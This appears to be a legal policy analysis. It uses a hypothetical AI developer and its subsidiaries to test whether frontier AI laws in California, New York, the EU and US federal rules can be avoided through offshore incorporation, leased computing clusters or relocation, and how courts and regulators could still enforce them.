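Some laws do let a company change its legal position by changing which of its entities contracts with users. In April 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had agreements with Facebook Ireland. Reuters reported that month that the company planned to move roughly 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to agreements with Facebook Inc. in California. The move was planned for shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May.

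Facebook confirmed the change and told Reuters that it would apply the same privacy protections everywhere. But the affected users would no longer be able to complain to Ireland's data protection authority, and the company would reduce its exposure to fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. The roughly 370 million users in Europe stayed with the Irish company.

The move worked because the GDPR applies on two territorial grounds. One covers personal data processed in connection with the activities of a company's establishment in the Union, wherever the people concerned live. A user in Brazil could benefit from European law because an Irish company was responsible for their data. Facebook could weaken that connection to the Union by making its American company responsible instead.

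The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Moving European users' contracts to Facebook's California company would not have taken those users' data outside the law, because the users would still have been in the Union and Facebook would still have been offering them a service.

The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model only if it is placed on the EU market, and has no equivalent of the rule that made Facebook Ireland important. If Alder moved its European customers' contracts from an Irish subsidiary to San Francisco, it would still be supplying the model for use in the Union, so the Act would still apply. Moving its Brazilian customers' contracts would not help either, because the Act's duties concern the model itself. As long as Alder offers the same model in Madrid and São Paulo, it has to evaluate that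 model and reduce its risks, whichever company signs the contracts.

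## Rules that attach to where a company is incorporated or who owns the computers

A law that covers only companies incorporated in a certain country is even easier to escape than the GDPR rule that Facebook avoided, because a parent company can form a foreign subsidiary within days. The California, New York and EU laws use neither incorporation nor ownership of the computers to decide which developers they cover. Federal rules have used both, and some recent proposals in Congress would use them in new ways.

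### The 2024 reporting proposal

In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most capable models to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent these companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

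The proposal applied to a "covered U.S. person" that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The term covered:

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents
- entities organized under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches"
- individuals located in the United States.

A branch is part of the same company, so Alder would have had to report a training run at its own branch in Singapore. Alder Offshore is a separate company organized under foreign law, and the definition doesn't mention subsidiaries or control. Alder could therefore have avoided the rule by running its Singapore operation as a subsidiary instead of a branch, with the same staff, machines and building.

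Opening an American office wouldn't have brought a foreign company under the rule, because the definition's clause on being located in the United States covered only individuals. Read literally, the definition left out even a foreign company with all its engineers in San Francisco and all its computers in Texas.

The bureau could have argued that Alder itself conducts the run if its engineers start and supervise it from San Francisco. But the proposal didn't use the word "initiated", so it would have been harder to apply than the state laws to a parent that only ordered and paid for the run. The engineers were also covered persons as individuals, so an official who read the proposal very literally might have wanted notifications from them. The bureau presumably didn't intend that, since it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

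In structure C, Birch would have had to report its own training run if it were an American company. The proposal had no revenue threshold, so it didn't matter whether Alder controlled Birch. The rule would not have covered Birch if it were a foreign company.

The bureau focused on American companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about what American industry can supply for national defence. Basing a rule on incorporation also has the advantage of covering what a company does abroad, even if the company never sells its model. If Alder trained a model at its Singapore branch and used it only there, the proposal would have required a report, but New York's law and the EU Act would probably not have applied.

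*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposed rule when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its copy in November 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule, so it places no duties on anyone today.

### A parent's duty for a "controlled foreign entity"

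The US rules on outbound investment (31 CFR part 850) define a US person in nearly the same way but also deal with foreign subsidiaries. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and it covers transactions by a US person "or its controlled foreign entity".

A foreign company is a controlled foreign entity if a US person is its parent. A parent holds more than 50% of the company's votes or of the voting power on its board, directly or indirectly. The general partner or managing member of an entity also counts as its parent, as does the investment adviser to a pooled fund.

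Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024), the American parent must notify the Treasury of any transaction by the foreign company that the parent would have had to report if it had made the transaction itself. The parent must also take all reasonable steps to prevent the foreign company from making transactions that the rules would prohibit the parent from making. The factors for judging those steps include documented internal controls and a process for testing or auditing them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

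Alder Offshore is plainly a controlled foreign entity. A foreign Birch would not be one if Alder held 30% of the votes and had no majority on the board. Holding more shares through other companies could change that, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) explains how to count them:

- If Alder Offshore holds another 25% of Birch, all of that counts as Alder's, because Alder is Alder Offshore's parent. The total is 55%, so Alder is Birch's parent as well.
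- If the other shareholder is a company in which Alder has only a 40% stake, Alder counts 40% of that company's holding. If the company owns half of Birch, this adds 20 percentage points. Alder's total is exactly 50%, which isn't enough.
- Votes and board power do not add together. If Alder has 30% of the votes and 30% of the board's voting power, it does not have 60% of anything.

The percentage test is much easier to apply than the undefined term "control" in the state laws, but it is also easier to avoid. For example, a joint venture with two equal owners has no parent under the test, even if one owner dominates it in practice.

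The investment rules don't require Alder to report a training run in Singapore, but they would prohibit it from setting up Alder Offshore in China to develop its planned model. They cover transactions that establish a Chinese AI company as well as purchases of existing ones. Such a transaction is prohibited if the new company will develop an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Alder's planned model would use twelve times that many.

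These rules took effect on 2 January 2025. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations within 450 days, by March 2027. The existing rules continue in the meantime, but anyone using the 50% test in 2027 should check whether the Treasury has replaced it.

### Who answers for a computing cluster

Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The 2024 proposal would have applied this requirement to covered US persons. It defined a large cluster as a set of machines connected by networking of more than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum performance above 10^20 operations per second.

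That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 16-bit precision. A cluster of this size could train Alder's model in 14 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about five weeks at a more realistic 40% of that speed. If Alder waited ten weeks, it could use half as many chips and stay well below the threshold.

Many developers own few of the machines they train on. Anthropic, for example, has long relied on computers owned by Amazon and Google. If Alder rents time on an American cloud company's cluster, Alder doesn't acquire or possess the cluster. The cloud company possesses it and would have owed the report. But if Alder leases a whole data centre, controls who enters it and has the only right to use the machines, it may possess the cluster without owning it.

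Alder would still have had to report the training run if it had rented the computers, because that duty depended on who conducted the run. The cloud company's report would have shown officials where the computers were, while Alder's would have led them to ask what it was training there.

California's vetoed SB 1047 took another approach and placed its duty on whoever operated a cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered, the operator had to:

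- record who the customer was and how it paid
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- be able to shut down the computers that the customer was using.

A developer that ran its own machines had no customer, so this duty didn't apply to it, though the bill's rules for developers did. Moving the machines into a separate company would therefore have created an extra duty for the group. SB 53 has no such duty for cluster operators.

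### Moving the hardware into a separate company

Suppose Alder moves its computing cluster into a new company, sells all of that company's shares to investors and rents the cluster back. The new company would have to file any report required of the cluster's owner, but Alder would still choose the data, start the training run and sell the model.

Alder would therefore remain a large frontier developer under the state laws and the provider of any model it sold in Europe. The RAISE Act would still cover a model trained on machines in New York.

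The group could have avoided more by changing both where the company was incorporated and who owned the computers. Under the 2024 proposal, a hardware company incorporated abroad was not a covered US person, even if its machines were in Texas. If Alder only bought time on those machines, nobody would have had to report the cluster.

Requiring owners of large computing clusters to report them can still be useful because it gives officials a source of information other than the developer. Few companies own this much hardware, and they can report it before anyone has trained a model on it. The information is less independent if the developer controls the company that reports it.

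The table applies these rules to structures A and C. The row on controlled foreign entities is hypothetical and shows the Commerce proposal with the Treasury's control test added.

| Rule | Structure A: Alder Offshore trains | Structure C: Birch trains | If the developer leases the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: training reports | Escaped, unless Alder itself conducts the run | Birch reports if it is American and escapes if it is foreign | No change |
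| The same reports, extended to controlled foreign entities | Not escaped; Alder reports | An American Birch reports; a foreign Birch escapes if Alder has only 30% | No change |
| 2024 proposal: cluster reports | Escaped if Alder Offshore acquires the machines itself | Birch reports its own cluster if it is American | The duty usually moves to the owner |
| SB 1047: cluster operators | Incorporation abroad is not an exemption | The same | The operator has a duty |
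| SB 53, RAISE Act and EU AI Act | Incorporation makes no difference | The same | No change |

### The hooks in federal bills

Congress has not enacted any of the frontier AI bills its members proposed in 2025 and 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Most of the bills with detailed text base their coverage on a connection to interstate or foreign commerce, because the Constitution gives Congress power over both.

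Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations join a federal evaluation programme. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy such a system in interstate or foreign commerce unless its developer complied. Deployment includes selling the system, giving others access to it and releasing it as open source. The penalty would be $1 million a day. The bill's official text defines a developer by activities such as designing, coding and producing a system.

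This wording would work well against structures A and C. Alder Offshore or Birch could train the model abroad, but Alder couldn't sell it to Americans unless its developer took part in the programme. The ban applies to the seller as well as the developer, so the group would gain nothing by putting them in separate companies. The bill makes participation a condition of release but doesn't require officials to approve the model.

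The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. Alder Offshore would probably meet that test by supplying the model to Alder in San Francisco, and a foreign Birch would do so by licensing its model to Alder. The bill would not cover a foreign laboratory with no dealings with the United States.

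A developer is large under this bill if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. If Birch's revenue stayed at $120 million a year, it would easily pass the revenue test, so its status would depend on its spending. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no revenue would not be large, because a developer has to meet both tests.

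The FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but omits "directly", which the state laws include. Under a literal reading, Alder and Alder Offshore would not be affiliates if Alder held the shares itself, and Alder Offshore would have no revenue to count. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, and Alder would be a developer anyway if it initiated the training. But Congress should fix the definition if it takes up the bill again.

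The FRONTIER Act doesn't require approval before release, but the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, anyone who took over the model, and anyone else who knowingly helped continue the suspended activity. Alder therefore couldn't avoid an existing order by transferring the model to Alder Offshore or Birch.

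Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), the bill would require companies building advanced AI to have a federal charter, and anyone releasing an advanced model to the public to get federal approval first.

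The 2024 proposal covered companies formed under American law, so a developer could avoid it by forming a foreign company. A charter requirement would instead bar any company without a federal charter from building advanced AI, so incorporating abroad would not by itself avoid it. Whether Alder Offshore would need a charter to train a model abroad depends on how far the ban extends outside the country. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the bill penalizes circumventing its restrictions. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and measures such as export controls to prevent development abroad, which suggests that its sponsors don't expect the domestic ban to be enough.

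Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act also bases a rule on who owns the computers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and that high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both. Alder would therefore have to separate its machines from its models, the same step that would let it avoid a duty to report a cluster. If the rule treated each subsidiary as a separate company, Alder could put the machines in one and the models in another and still control both.

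## Whether an authority can enforce against an offshore company or its parent

An official who concludes that a frontier AI law covers Alder Offshore still has to make the company comply. If Alder initiated the training, the official can proceed against Alder in San Francisco, which avoids most of the difficulties of enforcing against a company abroad. Those difficulties remain if Alder Offshore is the only developer, or if the official can't prove what Alder decided.

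### A court's power over a foreign company

The US Constitution's due process clause limits which companies a state's courts can judge. They can hear every kind of claim against a company only if it is "at home" in the state, which normally means it is incorporated or headquartered there. The Supreme Court applied that limit in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), which stopped Argentine plaintiffs from suing the German carmaker in California over events in Argentina. Alder is at home in California, so the state's courts can hear any kind of claim against it, but Alder Offshore is not at home in any American state.

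Elsewhere, the claim must relate to activities that the company deliberately directed at the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a machine that a British manufacturer had sold through an independent American distributor injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer, though the justices in the majority disagreed about why. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), by contrast, Ford had to defend lawsuits in Montana and Minnesota over cars it had first sold in other states, because it marketed, sold and repaired the same models in both states.

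Federal appeals courts have recently applied these rules to companies that deal with customers online:

- In *Herbal Brands v. Photoplaza* (2023), New York companies that regularly sold goods to Arizona customers through Amazon had to answer a lawsuit in Arizona.
- In *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024), a Chinese seller took orders and payments for dolls from New York, then cancelled the orders and refunded the money. New York's courts had power over it even though no doll ever arrived.
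- In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian accused a Canadian payments company of putting tracking software on his phone. He could sue in California, although the company treated shoppers there like shoppers everywhere else.

If Alder Offshore sells access to New Yorkers, it will have little chance of avoiding New York's courts. It has a better argument if Alder signs every contract, because courts don't ordinarily treat a parent's dealings as its subsidiary's. But *Nicastro* involved an independent distributor and only a few machines, whereas Alder Offshore may itself run the servers that answer New York customers. California can also rely on Alder Offshore's delivery of the model to San Francisco.

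A federal frontier law could reach further than a state law. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that due process doesn't limit federal courts in the same way as state courts, and it upheld a statute that let American terrorism victims sue two foreign organizations. Congress might therefore be able to give federal courts jurisdiction over a foreign developer whose ties are to the country as a whole.

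### Serving papers abroad

The authority must also deliver the court papers lawfully. The Hague Service Convention, a treaty with more than 80 members, governs delivery between member countries. Each member has a central office that receives foreign papers and delivers them, which can take months.

An authority can avoid the treaty by completing service inside the United States. In *Volkswagenwerk AG v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court let a plaintiff serve the German carmaker through its American subsidiary, because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as its agent. In Alder's group, the American company is the parent. Whether serving Alder would count as serving Alder Offshore depends on state law and on how far Alder acts for the subsidiary.

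A foreign company can sometimes be served by post or email. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Water Splash v. Menon* (2017) that the Hague Service Convention allows service by post if the receiving country hasn't objected and the court's own law permits it. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), an appeals court approved email service on a Costa Rican gambling company that was otherwise hard to serve. But in *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), a federal judge in New York held that the convention doesn't allow email service on sellers in China.

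New York's disclosure statement gives an authority only limited help. According to the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the statement must name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries, but the Act doesn't make any of them an agent for receiving a lawsuit.

### Documents held by an offshore company

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a new power to inspect a developer's files. The attorneys general of California and New York can already issue subpoenas under their general powers, but a foreign company might ignore a subpoena unless a court with jurisdiction over it orders compliance. Both acts require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator at least knows that a full version should exist.

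A court that has power over a company can order it to produce documents kept abroad. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987), two French manufacturers argued that an American court had to seek the documents through a treaty on evidence, and that French law forbade them to hand the documents over. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that such a law doesn't remove a court's power to order production, though judges should weigh the other country's interests.

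An investigator can also ask Alder for its subsidiary's papers. A company must produce documents within its control, which ordinarily include those of a subsidiary it wholly owns. Birch's files are harder to get through Alder. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the appeals court that covers California held that control means a legal right to obtain the documents, and it refused to order an American accounting firm to produce the files of a separate Swiss firm in the same international network. A 30% shareholder rarely has such a right, so the investigator would need to find one in the licence or the shareholders' agreement, or seek the files from Birch itself.

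### Collecting from a company with no local assets

Courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. In *United States v. Inkley* (1988), a man had left Florida while on bail, and the US government won a civil judgment for the money his bail bond required him to pay if he didn't return. England's Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because the bond's purpose was to enforce American criminal law. Foreign courts would probably also refuse to enforce a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

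The state would therefore look for property within reach of American courts. If Alder owed Alder Offshore licence fees, a court could order Alder to pay the state instead. New York's highest court went further in *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009) and held that a court with power over a bank could order it to hand over a debtor's share certificates held outside New York. But in *Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands v. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* (2013), the same court refused to make a parent bank surrender money held by its Caribbean subsidiary, because a parent doesn't possess what its subsidiary holds merely by controlling it.

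Alder presumably puts capital into Alder Offshore when the subsidiary needs money, which leaves no regular debt for a court to redirect. A state could challenge a transfer that Alder Offshore made to keep property from its creditors, but that is of little use if Alder Offshore never had much property.

### State penalties and what remains for Birch

Section 22757.15 of California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Section 1427 of New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general of each state brings the case, and both laws penalize the same four failures by a large frontier developer:

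- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a false statement that the law forbids
- failing to report an incident
- departing from its own safety framework.

Alder earns $3 million in less than four and a half hours. The total penalty could rise if a court counted each day as a new violation, but neither section specifies how to count them. New York does set a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement, which suggests that the legislature specified daily penalties when it wanted them. That penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The supervising office can impose it after a hearing and add any unpaid share of the office's costs.

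A group can also keep some of its New York penalties at the lower maximum. If Alder Offshore has already broken the law and Alder gives the next model to a new subsidiary, the maximum penalty for that subsidiary's first violation would be $1 million.

If Alder doesn't control Birch, none of these penalties applies to Birch, apart from the unclear "large frontier model" provision in section 1428. If Birch breaks one of the duties it still has, four other routes to a sanction remain:

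- California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. The court can order the company to stop and impose up to $2,500 per violation.
- New York's Executive Law section 63(12) lets the attorney general seek an order against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. One late report might not be enough.
- A court order gives the state a stronger threat, because a company that disobeys it risks fines for contempt.
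- Birch's safety staff in California can sue if it retaliates against them for reporting dangers. Once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, Birch must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Birch could object to the first two by arguing that the legislatures deliberately limited penalties to large developers. The state would answer that both acts preserve remedies under existing law. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that another statute blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither for a small developer that files no report, so the state has the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

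### The EU's representative and its powers over a model

The EU reduces the problem of distance by requiring a contact inside its territory. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider established outside the Union must appoint a representative there, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market. The representative has to:

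- check that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties
- keep the documentation available for ten years
- give the Commission's AI Office information on request and cooperate with its actions.

Officials may address the representative instead of the provider, which avoids most difficulties in serving legal documents abroad. But Article 101 allows fines on providers and doesn't mention their representatives, so William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* overstates the position when it concludes that these rules ensure someone within the EU's jurisdiction can always be held accountable. The representative must also resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why, so the office loses its local contact just as it learns of a possible breach.

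Since August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers to demand documents and information, and to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can use these powers. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

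Alder Offshore could refuse to open its servers in Singapore, and the European Commission has no power to seize them, but it can fine the company for refusing. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act.

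For a company like Alder, losing the market would usually cost more than any fine. If a quarter of its revenue came from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost $1.5 billion.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement is ongoing, that period starts only when it ends. A request for information restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus the length of any court case, so a group can't expect a short delay to protect it. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, but Alder's planned model is too new to benefit.

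A Commission decision that imposes a fine is enforceable in every member state, so the fine can be collected from Alder's European bank accounts and from payments its customers owe it. Collecting is harder if the provider has nothing in Europe. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office, €20 million under the GDPR in 2022. When the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, the authority said that the company didn't seem to have changed its conduct, and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

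### Whose turnover sets the EU fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's "annual total worldwide turnover" in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million.

In structure A, Alder is the provider, so its own $6 billion turnover counts and the cap is about $180 million. If Alder Offshore is the only provider, perhaps because it designed the model on its own account and sells it under its own brand, the cap depends on whether the group's turnover counts. Alder Offshore has no turnover, so its cap alone would be €15 million, or about $17.5 million. If the group's turnover counted, the cap would again be about $180 million, roughly ten times as much.

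EU data protection law uses the group's turnover to set the maximum fine. The leading case, *ILVA* (2025), concerned a Danish furniture chain owned by the Lars Larsen Group. Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* reports that the prosecutor recommended a fine of 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, while the first court imposed 100,000 based on the chain's own. The EU's Court of Justice held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a competition law term for an economic unit that can include several companies. Ropes & Gray note that this applies even if the parent had no responsibility for the breach. The court had taken the same approach in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), which IEU Monitoring summarizes.

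*ILVA* doesn't settle the question for AI models. The GDPR's provision on fines uses the word "undertaking", and one of its recitals gives the word its competition-law meaning. Article 101 of the AI Act instead refers only to "providers" and "their" turnover. The Act's drafters knew the term "undertaking", since Article 99, on fines for other breaches, bases its percentage caps on an undertaking's turnover. The Commission's implementing regulation doesn't address the difference.

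A closer comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also caps fines based on the turnover of the "provider". On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under that law. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine wasn't based on the revenues of Elon Musk's other businesses. How the Commission set this one fine doesn't establish the highest fine it could have imposed.

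A court case about the X decision may clarify whom the Commission can enforce against. According to the EUR-Lex summary, the applicant argues that the Commission wrongly read "provider" to include everyone connected to the platform's provider through shareholding or other control. If the court accepts this broad reading, the Commission could argue for reading "provider" the same way in the AI Act. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

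For now, the wording supports basing the cap on the provider's own turnover, and courts are reluctant to read penalty provisions more broadly than their text. The best argument for using the group's turnover is that Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and €15 million may not deter a group of Alder's size. An official should treat €15 million as the secure cap for Alder Offshore and $180 million as one the Commission would have to defend in court. The group's wealth may also affect the size of a fine below the cap. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains that, in *ILVA*, the court considered the undertaking's real economic capacity when setting the actual fine.

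Birch's cap is €15 million because 3% of its revenue is only $3.6 million. It is still much more exposed in Europe than in California or New York.

### Piercing the veil

If Alder Offshore can't pay, the state may ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and make Alder pay instead. Owning all of a company's shares isn't enough, and neither is sharing directors with it.

California courts hold a parent liable for its subsidiary's conduct only if the two companies have so little separation that they are really one, and if treating the conduct as the subsidiary's alone would be unjust. The Court of Appeal set out this test in *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000). Judges look at whether the companies mixed their money, ignored formalities such as board meetings, or left the subsidiary with too little capital for its business. New York's test, from *Morris v. New York State Department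 of Taxation and Finance* (1993), requires the owner to have completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong against the plaintiff.

Alder Offshore's lack of money would help the state with the first part of California's test. But a group with good lawyers will hold board meetings, keep separate accounts and give the subsidiary enough cash to pay its ordinary bills. It would then not be enough for the state to show that the structure made a penalty hard to collect.

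Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 reported American cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. The rate was somewhat lower when the owner was a company rather than an individual. Thompson found no case in which a court pierced the veil of a publicly traded company to reach its shareholders. Weak claims often settle or never reach court, so the success rate across all claims may be lower.

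The court may also apply the law of the country where Alder Offshore was incorporated. Many offshore centres follow English law, which is particularly strict about piercing the corporate veil. In *Prest v. Petrodel* (2013), the leading judgment limited piercing to cases where a person uses a company to evade an existing duty. Alder could respond that it formed Alder Offshore before any duty arose. An earlier case, *Adams v. Cape Industries* (1990), is even closer to Alder's situation. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce an American judgment against an asbestos company that had worked through subsidiaries in the United States. It accepted that a group may arrange its companies so that liability for future activities falls on one of them rather than another.

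### Holding the parent liable for its own part

Showing what the parent itself did is often easier than piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's chemical plant. The Supreme Court held that control of the subsidiary didn't make the parent liable unless the government could pierce the veil. But the parent would be liable as an operator in its own right if it had managed the plant, particularly its handling of pollution. An authority could use the state laws' phrase "initiated the training" to reach Alder in a similar way, so the records of who ordered the run matter more than the subsidiary's board minutes.

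Someone injured by a model may also be able to sue the developer's parent company. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue an English parent over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, because the parent had arguably taken on enough responsibility for the mine to owe them a duty of care. A similar claim against Alder would concern the injury, so it wouldn't help a state collect a penalty for a missing report.

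EU competition law makes it much easier to hold parents liable. In *Akzo Nobel v. Commission* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary's shares is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it. The Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel unless the parent rebuts the presumption, which parents rarely manage to do. *Goldman Sachs v. Commission* (2021) extended the presumption to an investor that held all the voting rights but not all the shares.

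That presumption would clearly cover Alder Offshore, while for Birch the Commission would have to prove decisive influence from the facts. But the AI Act doesn't expressly adopt this rule for model providers, so the Commission would have to persuade a court to apply it or show that Alder itself is the provider.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported in the law's first eleven months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised, which OpenAI denied. California's first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymized, so they may not show which company in a group made a report.

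In the EU, the implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has since sent model providers requests for information but doesn't appear to have fined any provider or restricted a model. It has also opened a complaints channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model. This could matter for an offshore developer because a European customer may notice missing documentation before an official does.

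## What a frontier developer would have to move, and who could stop it

A state can enforce its law against Alder because Alder runs its business from San Francisco. A group that wanted more protection than a foreign subsidiary gives would have to move people, computers or the parent company abroad, and a government might try to prevent that.

### Three moves and their costs

The cheapest move is to register a subsidiary and leave everything else in place. Alder Offshore needs a registered office, directors and accounts, which cost very little for a group with $6 billion in revenue. This avoids only laws that apply based on where a developer is incorporated, and the California, New York and EU laws don't depend on that.

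Moving the training and the staff is harder. Alder's planned run would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for ten weeks at a realistic speed. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $170 million. Alder would pay roughly that in Texas too, so the extra cost of moving the run is whatever a foreign data centre charges above the American price. Alder may also need an export licence to put advanced chips in some countries. It would also have to persuade its researchers to emigrate, or replace them. If the executives who approve the training stay in San Francisco, California can still argue that Alder initiated it.

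To move the parent, the group would put a foreign company at the top, usually by having shareholders swap their Alder shares for shares in the new company. This may not save much tax. If the old shareholders end up with at least 80% of the new parent, US law generally still taxes it as an American company unless the group has substantial business in the new country. If the executives stay in San Francisco, the new parent also remains at home in California for lawsuits.

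| Move | Main costs | Hooks it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Register a subsidiary; staff and sales stay | Fees and paperwork | Incorporation, for that company |
| Move training and staff abroad | Computers, relocation, lost staff, export licences | Training location; compute ownership, if the group rents; doing business, if the offices close |
| Move the parent abroad | Tax, shareholder approval, new financing, a possible federal response | Incorporation, for the whole group; doing business, only if the headquarters moves too |

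None of these moves exempts Alder from a law that applies because of its sales in New York or the EU, unless it also gives up its customers there.

### The argument that frontier companies can't leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 paper from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop the largest version of this move, in which a company goes abroad to free itself from the US government. Such a company couldn't keep relying on American cloud providers, so it would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

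The president could use two existing powers without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips, and shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research thinks IEEPA would apply even if the chips stayed in the US, because almost any relocation involves a foreign landlord, bank or supplier. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

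A company could hardly leave in secret. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. The restrictions would also bind the banks, shippers and cloud companies whose help the company would need.

The developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could press chip manufacturers to refuse the developer's new orders by threatening their access to American equipment and software. The developer would also lose its American investors and bank accounts, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to avoid it.

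Redwood Research also expects the president to use these powers, because a departure would be major news and both parties describe AI leadership as a matter of national security. Moving to an allied country would offer limited protection, since the United States has pressed its allies before, for example over sanctions on Iran. Redwood concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave in order to avoid regulation.

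The author makes several concessions, some of them in replies to readers of the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*:

- Staff can probably move abroad, including to foreign competitors, and can take their private money.
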